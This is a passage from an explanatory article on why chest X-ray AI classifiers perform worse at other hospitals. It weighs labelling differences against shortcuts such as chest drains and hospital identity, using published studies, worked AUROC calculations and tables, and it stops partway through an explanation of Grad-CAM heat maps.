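Cohen and colleagues also found that networks trained on a hospital's own images did better there than networks trained on larger amounts of data from elsewhere. This result is the basis for their warning about local biases in the labels. But a locally trained network also learns from the local scanners, patients and shortcuts, so the result is consistent with every explanation.

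### The argument from variation by finding

The argument for concept shift is that one network computes all its scores from the same image, so it should have done worse on every finding if the Spanish images simply looked different. Some findings transferred well, so on this argument the labels must differ, and by more for some findings than for others. Cohen and colleagues list several possible reasons: errors by labelling programs, different readings of the same report, the habits of particular clinics, and differences in medical culture. They compare the cultural differences to the word "football", which means one game in the United States and another elsewhere.

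A network's performance can drop unevenly across findings without any difference in labelling, because a change in the images need not affect all findings alike. A shortcut can be specific to one finding, as chest drains are to pneumothorax. At a hospital with fewer drains, a network that relies on them would do worse on pneumothorax, while its scores for an enlarged heart might not change.

Even without a shortcut, changes in the images can affect some findings more than others. Rafferty and Rajan point out that lowering an X-ray's resolution can hide small nodules but leave an enlarged heart easy to see. Small findings are harder to detect even without such changes. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Classification Tasks of Chest X-ray AI*, tested ten published models on twelve collections from six countries. With thresholds set to catch 95% of positive cases, the models' average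 specificity was 0.34 for findings that spread through the lungs and 0.15 for findings confined to one spot.

How well a network works at other hospitals also depends on which findings it is trained on together. *Towards Generalizable Machine Learning for Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Multitask Learning* trained networks on every pair of seven findings. Changing only the finding it was paired with in training raised or lowered a finding's AUROC at other hospitals by up to 10%, about as much as several of the changes in the NIH and PadChest table.

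The rises in the table are harder to explain by shortcuts, because a network that loses a shortcut should get worse. They could reflect better labels in Spain. Suppose that a share α of the images labelled positive are really negative, that a share β of those labelled negative are really positive, and that these errors are unrelated to the network's scores among patients with the same true state. Then

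measured AUROC − 0.5 = (1 − α − β) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

If the network recognised pneumonia equally well in both countries, a rise in AUROC from 0.73 to 0.83 would mean that the factor (1 − α − β) is about 70% as large for the NIH labels as for PadChest's. A difference between hospitals in how often labels are wrong is an annotation shift, so this would support Cohen and colleagues' conclusion. But the AUROC would also rise if the Spanish patients had more advanced pneumonia, which is easier to see.

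Rafferty and Rajan left infiltration out of their own study because the term is too ambiguous or broad. This gives an independent reason to suspect the infiltration labels, and makes concept shift a more convincing explanation for infiltration than for nodules. However, the argument depends on knowing how doctors use the word, and could not have been made from the pattern of scores alone.

### Agreement between networks

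Cohen and colleagues also checked whether networks trained on different collections gave the same answers on the same images. They used Cohen's kappa, a standard measure that discounts agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of images on which two networks agree, and p_e is the share expected if their answers were unrelated. If each network flags 10% of images, they agree on 82% by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so agreement on 91% gives a kappa of only 0.5.

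Some pairs of networks both performed well but disagreed in their predictions. Other pairs agreed with each other and both performed poorly.

The pairs of networks that agreed but performed poorly are better evidence for concept shift than the variation by finding. If each network had learned a shortcut peculiar to its own training hospital, the two would usually fail on different images at a third. If they give the same answers there, they are probably responding to the same feature, which may be the disease itself, with the third hospital's labels defining it differently. The objection about drains still partly applies, since drains are common in many hospitals and both networks could have learned to rely on them. Both could also have learned the same mistakes if similar programs labelled their training images.

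### Testing whether the concepts match

In another experiment, Cohen and colleagues trained a single network on several collections at once. Its early layers turned each image into a list of features *h*, which all the collections shared. The last layer had a separate list of weights *w* for each finding in each collection, so that "pneumonia at NIH" and "pneumonia at PadChest" were different outputs. Each output was a logistic regression on the shared features:

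score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w* · *h* + *b*)))

For each finding, the researchers added a penalty for the distance between the weights of every pair of collections. They reasoned that if two hospitals mean the same thing by pneumonia, one list of weights should serve both, and the penalty would make their two lists merge. If the lists stayed apart, the concept would differ between the hospitals. When the distances were averaged over three training runs, the weights for some findings had merged more easily than those for others.

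A weakened spurious correlation would also keep the weights apart. In the artefact scenario from the earlier worked example, the portable machine's marker needs a positive weight at site A and none at site B, even though both sites label patients the same way. Merged weights don't prove that the concepts match either, because the penalty applied only to the last layer. If the early layers could tell the hospitals apart, they could produce different features for each, and the same weights would then give different answers. The experiment shows that the relationship between features and labels, P(Y|X), differs more for some findings than for others, but it doesn't identify the cause.

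Cohen and colleagues found that different groups' labels for the same NIH images agreed poorly. This is the study's most direct evidence for concept shift. The comparison involved no network, and differences in scanners, patients or shortcuts cannot explain the disagreement. However, it does not show how much of a network's lost performance comes from the labels.

### Seven architectures on four collections

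As a further check, the table gives the AUROC from Rafferty and Rajan's more recent study, averaged over their seven network designs and six labels. Internal tests are in bold.

| Trained on | Tested on CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR | NIH | PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | **0.81** | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.52 | **0.86** | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| NIH | 0.51 | 0.62 | **0.90** | 0.82 |
| PadChest | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.81 | **0.94** |

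The average is 0.88 in internal tests and 0.63 in external ones. The researchers used only posteroanterior X-rays, in which the beam enters through the patient's back. Portable machines mostly send it through the front, so shortcuts based on portable images probably contributed little to these drops.

Networks transferred badly between MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, even though the same program labelled both. Those trained on MIMIC-CXR averaged 0.52 on CheXpert, barely better than guessing. Networks transferred best between the NIH collection and PadChest, which come from different countries and were labelled by different methods. These results suggest that the choice of labelling program was not the main problem. They do not rule out concept shift, because radiologists in Boston and at Stanford may still write their reports differently.

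The individual networks provide stronger evidence. After training on MIMIC-CXR, ResNet101 and ResNeXt101 had almost the same AUROC in the internal test, 0.872 and 0.875. On PadChest, ResNet101 scored 0.860 and ResNeXt101 scored 0.485. Both networks learned from the same MIMIC-CXR labels and were tested against the same PadChest labels, so concept shift cannot explain the difference. And since ResNet101 did nearly as well on PadChest as on MIMIC-CXR, the two datasets' labels must be reasonably compatible, at least on average over the six labels.

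Rafferty and Rajan conclude that the choice of training and test collections matters more than the design of the network. Their results from training on PadChest and testing on NIH fit that conclusion, since all seven designs scored between 0.806 and 0.830, but their results from training on MIMIC-CXR and testing on PadChest do not. They trained each network only once, so the gap between the two designs could also be due to chance in training.

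The drops that Rafferty and Rajan report are also unusually large. When Lenga, Schulz and Saalbach (2020), in *Continual Learning for Domain Adaptation in Chest X-ray Classification*, moved a network from the NIH collection to MIMIC-CXR, its AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.77 for pneumothorax and from 0.88 to 0.76 for an enlarged heart. In the same move, Rafferty and Rajan's networks fell from 0.90 to 0.62 on average. An average close to 0.5 means that a network has lost almost all its ability to rank images, even for plain signs such as a large collection of fluid around the lung. Differences in labelling habits are unlikely to cause drops that large on their own. A mismatch in how the images were processed seems more likely to explain the worst cases.

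Differences between patients may account for some of the rest. One of the networks trained on NIH images had an AUROC of 0.938 on held-out NIH images of patients aged 40 to 64 and 0.612 on those of older patients. Patients over 65 account for 12% of the NIH images used in the study and 63% of the PadChest images. A change in patients' ages could therefore lower a score substantially without any change in the labels.

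Rafferty and Rajan also had two radiologists check the labels of 120 images from each of MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, 20 per label. For enlarged hearts, the two agreed with 80% and 95% of the MIMIC-CXR labels, but with only 50% and 65% of the CheXpert labels. If the radiologists were right, and the images labelled negative really were negative, then by the formula above a network with a measured AUROC of 0.80 for enlarged hearts on MIMIC-CXR would get about 0.70 on CheXpert, even if it recognised them equally well in both. Twenty images per label is a small sample, and the radiologists disagreed with each other on about a fifth of all the images. Still, the audit suggests that a difference in label errors could cause a moderate drop in AUROC.

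### Recognising the hospital from the image

A network can exploit differences between hospitals only if it can detect them. Rafferty and Rajan trained a network to identify which of four collections an image came from, using only the pixels. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The network was right for 90% of the CheXpert images and at least 99.9% of the images from each of the other three collections. The researchers suggest that the likely clues were differences in scanners, image processing and text printed on the images.

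This shows that a shortcut is available, but not that a disease classifier uses it. Training at one hospital does not reward a classifier for identifying the hospital, because the hospital is the same for every training image and so cannot help predict the disease.

When developers pool collections in which a disease is more common at one hospital than at another, a program can perform well by identifying the hospital instead of the disease. In the data used by Rafferty and Rajan, pneumothorax accounts for 10% of the labels in CheXpert and 0.2% of those in PadChest. If a developer pooled the two, a program that gave every CheXpert image a high score and every PadChest image a low one would have an AUROC of about 0.79 for pneumothorax. Its AUROC within either hospital would be 0.5, so testing on each hospital separately would reveal the problem.

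Similar clues can also exist within a single hospital. If the emergency department prints different text on its X-rays than the outpatient clinic does, and its patients are sicker, the text predicts disease. A network that can identify the hospital from such marks could probably also identify the department. To find out whether a disease classifier uses the marks this way, researchers have to change them or examine the network's internals.

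Visible differences between images also poorly predict how much performance will drop. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* cites a large study by Kore and colleagues of chest X-rays over time, in which signs of drift in the images and in the model's outputs could change differently from the model's overall performance.

### One label that stood out

*Domain Shift Analysis in Chest Radiographs Classification* (Chandrashekar, Goethert and colleagues, 2025) found a much more selective failure among American military veterans. The network was trained on MIMIC-CXR, which the paper describes as mainly critical care patients at a Boston hospital. It was tested on 259,361 X-rays from outpatients (93% men) of the Veterans Healthcare Administration in the same city. Only two of 14 labels had a significantly lower AUROC among the veterans: enlarged cardiomediastinum, a widening of the heart and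 the central part of the chest, and support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers.

The researchers labelled the veterans' reports once with CheXpert, a rule-based program, and once with CheXbert, which uses a language model. They scored the same network against each set of labels.

| Label | MIMIC-CXR, held-out | Veterans, CheXpert labels | Veterans, CheXbert labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | 0.727 | 0.519 | 0.600 |
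| Support devices | 0.876 | 0.793 | 0.804 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.793 | 0.753 | 0.862 |
| Pneumonia | 0.713 | 0.683 | 0.755 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.813 | 0.868 | 0.898 |

The labels seem to be part of the problem with enlarged cardiomediastinum. From the same reports, the CheXpert labeler marked 33,970 images as positive and the CheXbert labeler only 7,466. The share of positive images also varies widely between hospitals, from 49% in CheXpert to 18% in MIMIC-CXR, 5% at a Japanese hospital and under 1% at a Chinese one in the data used by Xu and colleagues. Some of that range must come from differences between patients, but the finding has no sharp boundary, so labeling can also depend heavily on local custom.

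Chandrashekar and colleagues suggest instead that the network had seen too few examples of the finding. Their results do not support this well, because fractures and lung lesions were rarer in the training collection, yet AUROC for them fell by less than half as much. The labelling program cannot explain the whole drop either, since AUROC was still only 0.600 with CheXbert's labels. The remaining gap could come from how the veterans' radiologists use the term, differences between the patients, or a shortcut that worked only in the hospital's inpatients.

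The result for support devices could have an explanation other than shortcuts or concept shift. Intensive care patients have breathing tubes and drains, while outpatients are more likely to have pacemakers. The network may have done worse because the label covered different objects.

The results on the veterans are a rough test of whether the network relied on chest drains to detect pneumothorax. Few outpatients have a chest drain, so a network that depended on drains should have done worse on the veterans than at the training hospital. This network's AUROC was higher, which suggests that it did not depend heavily on drains. However, the held-out MIMIC-CXR test had only 144 positive cases, and the increase was not statistically significant.

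### What an external drop establishes

A fall in AUROC alone shows that a network's scores separate positive from negative labels less well at the new hospital, but not why. Xu and colleagues found that, at 95% sensitivity, the specificity of three leading models was 0.09 to 0.15 lower on hospitals' own collections than on public benchmarks. They name differences in patients, image acquisition, prevalence and label definitions as possible reasons, but their comparison cannot separate the effects of these differences.

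Training a second network at the new hospital helps distinguish the effect of a harder test from the effect of having trained elsewhere. AuntMinnie's *Accuracy of AI algorithms may drop with independent data* describes a network trained at Rhode Island Hospital to separate normal from abnormal X-rays. Its AUROC was 0.960 there and 0.855 on NIH images, a drop of 0.105. A network of the same design trained on NIH images reached only 0.900 on them, so 0.060 of the drop arose because the NIH test was harder even for a locally trained network, whether because of its images or its labels. The other 0.045 was a disadvantage of having trained elsewhere, which can still reflect local labelling habits as well as local shortcuts.

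Training several networks from different random starting points would show how much of a drop in performance is due to chance. Testing different network designs also helps, because if one transfers well, the labels at the two hospitals must be similar. Scoring the same predictions against a second set of labels, as Chandrashekar and colleagues did, shows how much the result depends on who or what labelled the images.

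Recording the suspected shortcut and the severity of the disease in each image adds the most information. In the invented example of the classifier that missed 80 pneumothoraces, someone could note the width of the gap and whether a drain is present in all 200 positive X-rays. They could then look at the large collapses without a drain and the small collapses with one. A classifier that relies on drains would miss the large ones and flag the small ones, while a classifier that had learned the training hospital's 1 cm rule would do the opposite.

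## Experiments that change the suspected shortcut and keep the labels

Researchers have compared how classifiers perform on collapsed lungs with and without chest drains. They have also changed how often an artefact accompanies a disease in the training data, and added artefacts to images. In all these experiments, the labelling criterion stays fixed while the artefact, or its link to the label, varies. If a classifier's performance changes with the artefact, a difference in labelling criteria cannot be the reason.

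This reasoning works only if nothing else changes. Comparing X-rays with and without drains also means comparing treated patients with untreated ones, who may differ in how ill they are and how reliable their labels are. Adding an artefact to a digital image avoids those differences, but the artefact may not look like a real one.

### Splitting the test set by drain

The simplest design needs no new training. For *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, the radiologist Oakden-Rayner looked through the errors of a network that reproduced CheXNet on the NIH collection and found that many of the missed pneumothoraces were in patients without a chest drain. Oakden-Rayner then marked which pneumothorax X-rays in the test set showed a drain, which was 80% of them. The network's AUROC was 0.94 for pneumothorax X-rays with a drain and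 0.77 for those without.

The researchers also clustered the pneumothorax X-rays by the network's internal features, without using any information about drains. Drains appeared in 84% of the images in the low-error cluster and 17% of those in the high-error cluster.

A gap between subgroups can have causes other than a shortcut. In the same study, a hip-fracture network found 98% of all fractures but only 90% of the subtle ones, which are harder to see. Another network looked for abnormalities in X-rays of shoulders, arms and hands. Its AUROC was 0.98 for images with metal implants and 0.76 for worn joints, but the dataset's labels marked only 60% of the worn joints as abnormal.

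Label errors could also contribute to the drain gap, because Oakden-Rayner and colleagues expected the labels to be more accurate for patients with drains. But by the earlier formula for label errors, 39% of the positive labels for patients without drains would have to be wrong for label errors alone to lower the AUROC from 0.94 to 0.77.

*Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues) repeated the test with networks trained on CheXpert. Two data science students with no experience of medical images labelled drains in CheXpert until they had 300 pneumothorax X-rays that showed a drain. The drain labels for NIH images were Oakden-Rayner's. Every test set had 300 X-rays with a pneumothorax and 300 with neither a pneumothorax nor a drain. The table gives the average AUROC after training on 24,000 images.

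| Pneumothorax X-rays in the test | CheXpert | NIH |
|---|---|---|
| All with a drain | 0.847 | 0.811 |
| Half with a drain | 0.810 | 0.744 |
| None with a drain | 0.767 | 0.655 |

More data of the same kind helped little. With 4,000 training images, the gap between the top and bottom rows was 0.104 on CheXpert and 0.171 on NIH. With six times as many, it was still 0.080 and 0.156.

### Whether treated collapses are easier to see

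Doctors drain larger lung collapses more often, and larger collapses are easier to see. A network that looked only at the lung could therefore also do better on patients with drains. To rule this out, researchers have to know the size of each collapse as well as whether the patient has a drain.

*Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* recorded the size of the collapse and whether there was a chest drain for 1,476 X-rays of patients lying on their backs with one collapsed lung. At this Munich hospital, drains were about equally common at every size. They were present in 72% of patients with a gap under 1 cm, 76% of those with a gap of 1 to 2 cm, and 72% of those with a wider gap. This is probably because a drain shrinks the collapse it treats, so many of the small collapses had once been larger.

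Rudolph and colleagues also had 4,782 X-rays without a pneumothorax, 627 of which showed a drain. When only the negative X-rays in a comparison showed a drain, CheXNet's AUROC was 0.593 for gaps under 1 cm, 0.483 for gaps of 1 to 2 cm and 0.550 for wider ones. It could barely tell an untreated collapse of more than 2 cm from a lung with no collapse and a drain beside it. When only the positive X-rays showed a drain, its AUROC was between 0.801 and 0.875. This contrast appears within each size group, so the size of the pneumothorax cannot explain it.

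A collapsed lung without a chest drain might still be hard for anyone to see. Rudolph and colleagues checked this with 563 emergency department X-rays of upright patients who had no tubes. CheXNet's AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.719, against 0.837 for doctors in training outside radiology and 0.964 for radiologists in training. The signs were therefore visible in most cases. The comparison is slightly unfair to CheXNet, because the senior radiologists who set the reference standard worked at the same hospital and had trained the junior radiologists, who had probably learned the local criterion from them.

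Not all networks developed since CheXNet (2017) have this weakness. Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, tested a commercial network on subgroups that included patients with and without drains. Its AUROC for simple pneumothorax was 0.981 overall, and no subgroup's AUROC was lower by a clinically significant margin, which the researchers set at 0.05. Training to detect up to 124 findings may have helped the network distinguish drains from collapsed lungs, but the study did not compare it with a version trained on fewer findings.

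Chest drains remain a concern in newer studies. *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs* (2025) cites earlier reports that list them among the common causes of false alarms. *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* (2026) compared X-rays with CT scans taken around the same time. It excluded 22 of 136 collapsed lungs because doctors had inserted a drain between the two scans. This avoids comparing images from before and after treatment, and removes some of the drains that could inflate the result.

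### Tying an artefact to the label in training

Splitting a test set doesn't change the training data. If researchers choose the training images themselves, they can control how strongly an artefact predicts the label and see whether a network learns to use it.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) changed the suspected shortcut and kept the labels in an experiment with two hospitals, reported in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. In their data, 34.2% of X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York were positive for pneumonia, compared with only 1.2% of those in the NIH collection. A network trained on both had an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from the two hospitals combined and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

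The combined internal score made the external drop look larger than it was. On Mount Sinai images alone the network's AUROC was 0.805, and on NIH images alone it was 0.733, so it did about as well in Indiana as at its own training hospitals. The combined score was so high because pneumonia was much more common at Mount Sinai, and identifying the hospital was enough for an AUROC of 0.861.

To test the effect of this difference directly, Zech and colleagues drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients overall had pneumonia. The rate was 5% at both hospitals in the balanced set, but 9.9% at one and 0.1% at the other in the most skewed sets. Each image kept its label, and only the selection of images changed.

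The network trained on the balanced set did equally well on new images from the training hospitals and on images from Indiana. Networks trained on sets where pneumonia was about ten times as common at one hospital as at the other did better than the balanced network on new images with the same skew. However, they did significantly worse on the Indiana images than on those skewed images. Both results held whichever hospital had more pneumonia. The Indiana test had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its scores are imprecise, but the pattern is consistent with the networks having learned to recognise the hospital.

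The experiment shows that networks exploit a link between hospital and label, but not what causes it. Staff in Indiana labelled reports by hand, the NIH labels came from written rules, and Mount Sinai's came from a program trained on 405 hand-labelled reports. Mount Sinai's patients were older and many were inpatients, so more of them probably did have pneumonia. But if its radiologists or its labelling program also counted more cases as pneumonia, part of the gap between 34.2% and 1.2% came from labelling. An annotation shift between two hospitals can create a spurious correlation between hospital and label in a pooled training set, which a network can learn as a shortcut.

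Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, avoided this complication by using patients from a single hospital. For each of 1,296 patients with acute respiratory failure, at least two clinicians had reviewed the records and X-rays and judged whether heart failure was a cause. The researchers selected training patients so that a personal attribute matched the diagnosis perfectly. In one training set, for example, sex alone predicted who had heart failure. They compared the network trained on this set with one trained on a similar number of patients in whom sex and heart failure were unrelated.

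On 111 test patients in whom sex and heart failure were also unrelated, the network trained on ordinary data had an AUROC of 0.81, and the one trained on skewed data had 0.66. With pneumonia as the target, the same kind of skew lowered AUROC from 0.78 to 0.53 on MIMIC-CXR and from 0.82 to 0.63 on CheXpert. Skewing the training data by age, race, body mass index, marital status or type of insurance had similar effects. Insurance is not visible on an X-ray, and Jabbour and colleagues suggest that the network inferred it from signs of age such as bone density. Only skewing by pacemaker did no measurable harm, though very few patients had one.

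*SpurBreast* (Won, De Neve and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to MRI scans of breast cancer patients. The task was to identify which slices of a scan contained a tumour. In one training set, every slice with a tumour came from a 1.5-tesla scanner and every slice without one came from a 3-tesla scanner. Other sets linked tumours to different features in the same way. The validation images had the same link as the training images, while the test images came from randomly chosen patients. The table gives the accuracy of one network design, ResNet-50.

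| Feature linked to tumours in training | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (smallest random sample) | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Magnetic field strength | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| Image upright or upside down | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Ethnicity | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Menopausal status | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Type of surgery | 0.70 | 0.74 |

For field strength and orientation, the network learned almost nothing but the shortcut. When Won and colleagues repeated those two experiments ten times with different patients, test accuracy stayed at about 50%. People cannot tell the two scanners' images apart by eye, so a radiologist checking the training data would not have noticed the problem.

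In the lower half of the table, the type of surgery was linked to tumours as strictly as field strength was, but the network hardly used it, presumably because it is hard to detect in a single slice. A strong spurious correlation in the training data is therefore not enough to show that a network relies on it. The feature must also be easier for the network to detect than the disease.

Correlations in hospital data are seldom this perfect. *Source Matters* (Juodelyte, Lu and colleagues, 2024) varied the strength of the correlation by adding a small text tag, a smoothing filter or faint noise to anywhere from none to all of the positive training images. At test time, it reversed the correlation by putting the artefact on every negative image. Editing an image left the patient, the disease and the label unchanged.

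As the link grew stronger in training, performance rose on ordinary test images and fell on the reversed test. In lung CT scans, the tag lowered AUROC on the reversed test from 0.84 to 0.02 for a network pretrained on everyday photographs. At 0.02, the network ranked almost every healthy image above almost every diseased one. If unfamiliar images had only made its rankings random, the AUROC would have been about 0.5, so a value near zero is very strong evidence that the network relied on the artefact.

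Juodelyte and colleagues ran the same tests on networks pretrained on medical images. With the tag, AUROC fell to 0.22, compared with 0.02 for networks pretrained on photographs. With the smoothing filter, it fell from 0.83 to 0.60, compared with a fall from 0.70 to 0.01 for the photograph-pretrained networks. The two kinds of network had done about equally well on ordinary test images, so an internal test would not have shown which depended more on the artefact.

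Adding an artefact can also reveal a shortcut in a network that somebody else trained. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* cites an experiment in which drawing skin markings onto pictures of moles and other lesions reversed a network's classification. Chest drains are harder to add convincingly than tags or pen marks. Image generators can make more realistic edits, as in *RadEdit*, but researchers then have to check that the edit has not also altered the disease, which could make the original label wrong.

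### Adding a second hospital

Developers often train a classifier on data from more hospitals to make it more reliable. The engineered data of Zech and colleagues suggest that this could make it less reliable when the hospitals differ in how common the disease is. *When More is Less* (Compton, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested how often this happens with natural data. It used nine labels and four chest X-ray collections (MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, NIH and PadChest), and compared networks trained on one collection with networks trained on two.

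They tested both networks on four groups of images: positive and negative images from each hospital. They measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in whichever group the network did worst. This is low for a network that misses most of the disease at one hospital, even if its average accuracy is high.

Adding data from the second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 settings (43%), even though half of the test groups came from that hospital. The extra data nearly always raised this accuracy for enlarged hearts but often lowered it for pneumonia. For most diseases, the result was worse when the disease was rarer at the second hospital.

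To find out whether the networks were using the hospital as a shortcut, Compton and colleagues looked at which groups had gained accuracy and which had lost it. If a disease is more common at hospital A than at hospital B, a network that relies on the hospital will improve on A's positive images and B's negative ones, and get worse on A's negatives and B's positives. This pattern appeared in 37 of the 47 settings where worst-group accuracy fell.

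The researchers then removed the link by discarding negative images from the hospital with less disease until both hospitals had the same prevalence. They also repeated the comparisons with a fixed training set size, so that the number of images could not affect the result. The table shows the share of settings in which training on two hospitals was worse than training on one.

| | Prevalence as collected | Prevalence balanced |
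|---|---|---|
| All available images | 43% | 27% |
| Training set kept at its original size | 51% | 16% |

The bottom row is the fairer test of the shortcut, and the fall from 51% to 16% is good evidence that differences in prevalence caused much of the harm. But the fall probably overstates the role of the hospital shortcut. Discarding negative images also raises the overall share of positive ones, which makes a network more likely to flag disease. That alone would improve worst-group accuracy, because many of these networks flagged disease too rarely. For pneumonia, the median worst-group accuracy was only 0.16.

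A concept shift could also produce some of the pattern that Compton and colleagues attribute to a shortcut. Suppose hospital A counts every visible lung collapse as a pneumothorax, and hospital B counts only those wider than 1 cm. Pneumothorax will then be rarer in B's records. A network trained only on A will flag nearly all of B's positive X-rays, along with many small collapses that B labels negative. A network trained on both can recognise B's images and apply a stricter standard to them. It will get more of B's negatives right but miss some of B's positives that are only just over 1 cm. A shortcut would cause the same gains and losses at hospital B.

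Compton and colleagues say differences in labelling may be one reason the results varied between diseases, but they did not test this. They kept each image's label the same in every comparison, so a change in labels cannot explain why the two-hospital network did worse. But the hospitals may still have used different criteria to label their images, and the network could have learned that difference.

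### Removing the shortcut

If a shortcut causes a classifier's performance to drop at a new hospital, a network that no longer uses the shortcut should do better there on the same labels. Developers want to know whether fixing the shortcut would fix the problem, and this removal test comes closest to showing that.

Jabbour and colleagues first trained a network on two large chest X-ray collections, then on pneumonia in their own patients, where age and pneumonia were unrelated. They then trained only its last layer to detect heart failure, using data they had skewed so that age matched the diagnosis. On unskewed test patients, the AUROC was 0.84, compared with 0.66 for a network trained entirely on the skewed data. Performance fell again when they trained more of the network on the skewed data. The recovery to 0.84 shows that the skew had caused most of the drop in performance. This was expected,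 because the researchers had created the skew and the labels came from one hospital.

Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021), in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, tried to stop networks from relying on real chest drains. They reasoned that outlining the lung collapse in the training images would reduce this reliance. Their first such network learned from NIH images, with outlines on 47% of the positive ones. A later version learned from fewer images, more than half of them from other hospitals, and every positive image had an outline.

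They tested both networks on 3,062 X-rays from the Munich hospital where CheXNet had failed. The table gives the AUROC for patients with one collapsed lung.

| | Outlines on 47% of positives | Outlines on all positives |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 0.726 | 0.877 |
| Collapse with a drain | 0.767 | 0.892 |
| Collapse without a drain | 0.601 | 0.831 |

AUROC rose by 0.230 for patients without drains and by 0.125 for those with them, as one would expect if the drains had been part of the problem. The gap between the two groups shrank from 0.166 to 0.061, and for collapses wider than 1 cm it was no longer statistically significant. The Munich labels did not change, so the improvement can be explained without a conflict between them and the first network's training labels.

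A difference in labelling may still have played a part, because the new version differed in more than its reliance on drains. Its positive labels came from outlines that radiologists had verified, not from text-mined reports, and 3% of its training images came from the Munich hospital itself. Rueckel and colleagues could use only lung collapses large enough to outline, which also changed what counted as a positive example in training. A removal test isolates the shortcut's effect only if the training labels stay the same. Otherwise, the developer may have fixed a shortcut and a difference in labelling at the same time.

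Removing a shortcut can also work at the training hospital and fail elsewhere. In *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, some normally and others with methods meant to stop them from using age, sex or race as a shortcut. One of these methods, GroupDRO, concentrates training on the group on which the network does worst. Another is DANN, which here makes the features of different patient groups hard to tell apart.

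The researchers measured fairness by comparing how often the network missed disease in different groups. With ordinary training, the network's miss rate for enlarged hearts differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. GroupDRO and DANN could close this gap on new MIMIC-CXR images with little loss in AUROC.

The benefit was unreliable at other hospitals. Yang and colleagues tested the networks on a combination of five other collections, for 16 pairs of a label and a patient attribute. For some pairs, the networks that were fairest on MIMIC-CXR were also the fairest elsewhere. The correlation between the fairness gaps on MIMIC-CXR and those elsewhere was 0.98 for fluid around the lungs and age. But the correlation was negative for five pairs, so networks with smaller gaps on MIMIC-CXR tended to have larger ones elsewhere. Overall AUROC carried over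 much better than fairness.

These failures could have occurred even if the other hospitals labelled disease the same way. The methods may not have fully removed the shortcut, and some of the results support this. DANN had the smallest average gap at the other hospitals, and networks whose features contained the least information about patients' groups did better there than those that had been fairest on MIMIC-CXR. Removing one shortcut may also make a network rely more on another. Or the new hospital's scanner may affect images of some groups differently, for instance by making the lungs of larger patients harder to see.

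The researchers combined the collections, and patients in PadChest are much older than those in the NIH collection, so a difference between these hospitals can look like a difference between age groups in the combined test. If PadChest's labels were assigned by a different criterion, a network could seem unfair to older patients even if it treated patients of all ages alike within each hospital.

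Concept shift is therefore one of several possible reasons why performance might not recover when a shortcut is removed. A recovery is more informative, provided that the developer has not changed the training labels or added labels from the new hospital. If the network's predictions match the new hospital's labels much better once the shortcut is gone, those labels cannot have been the main cause of the failure.

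In the invented example, 50 of the 80 missed pneumothoraces were small and 30 were large but untreated. Suppose the developers retrain the network to ignore drains, and it now finds the 30 large ones but still misses the 50 small ones. Reliance on drains then caused at least the 30 large misses. The network's negative results for the other 50 might be correct under the training hospital's 1 cm rule, or those pneumothoraces might be too faint for it to detect.

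### How much of a drop a shortcut explains

Even a shortcut that a network certainly uses may account for only part of its drop in performance at a new hospital. The figures from Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues allow a rough estimate for chest drains. Suppose their network moves from Stanford, where half of the pneumothorax patients in the test set have a drain, to a hospital that is like the NIH Clinical Center except that no pneumothorax patients have one. Its AUROC would fall from 0.810 to 0.655, a total drop of 0.155.

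If the drains disappear first, AUROC falls by 0.043 at Stanford and then by another 0.112 with the move to the new hospital. If the move comes first, AUROC falls by 0.066 and then by another 0.089 when the drains disappear. The Shapley value, which averages over the two orders, attributes 0.066 of the drop to the drains and 0.089 to everything else that differs between the hospitals. This split is only approximate because the NIH scores varied by about 0.025 between training runs, but more than half of the drop probably has some cause other than the drains, even though drains are among the best-documented shortcuts in medical imaging.

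The bottom row of the table from Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues shows the same thing without averaging. None of the test images from either hospital showed a drain, but AUROC was 0.767 at Stanford and 0.655 at NIH. Drains may still have contributed indirectly, if the network relied on them so much in training that it never learned to recognise a collapsed lung reliably. But the difference could equally come from the scanners, smaller collapses among the NIH patients or errors in the NIH labels. Radiologists at NIH could also have reported faint collapses that those at Stanford would have left out. The experiment cannot separate these causes, because it changed the drains and kept every label.

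## Heat maps and probes that show what a model uses

The experiments on drains and artefacts test a network by changing its images. Researchers can also look inside a network for signs of a shortcut, mostly with heat maps and linear probes. A heat map marks the regions of an image that raise a prediction's score the most. A linear probe tests whether a feature, such as a chest drain, can be read from the numbers in one of the network's layers.

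### How Grad-CAM draws a heat map

The best-known method is Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced in a paper of the same name. A convolutional network, the usual kind for images, turns a picture into a stack of small grids, each of which records where some pattern occurs. Grad-CAM takes the last stack and calculates how much the pneumothorax score would change if the values in each grid rose slightly. The average change for grid *k* is its weight, α*ₖ*. If A*ₖ* is the grid's value at some position, then

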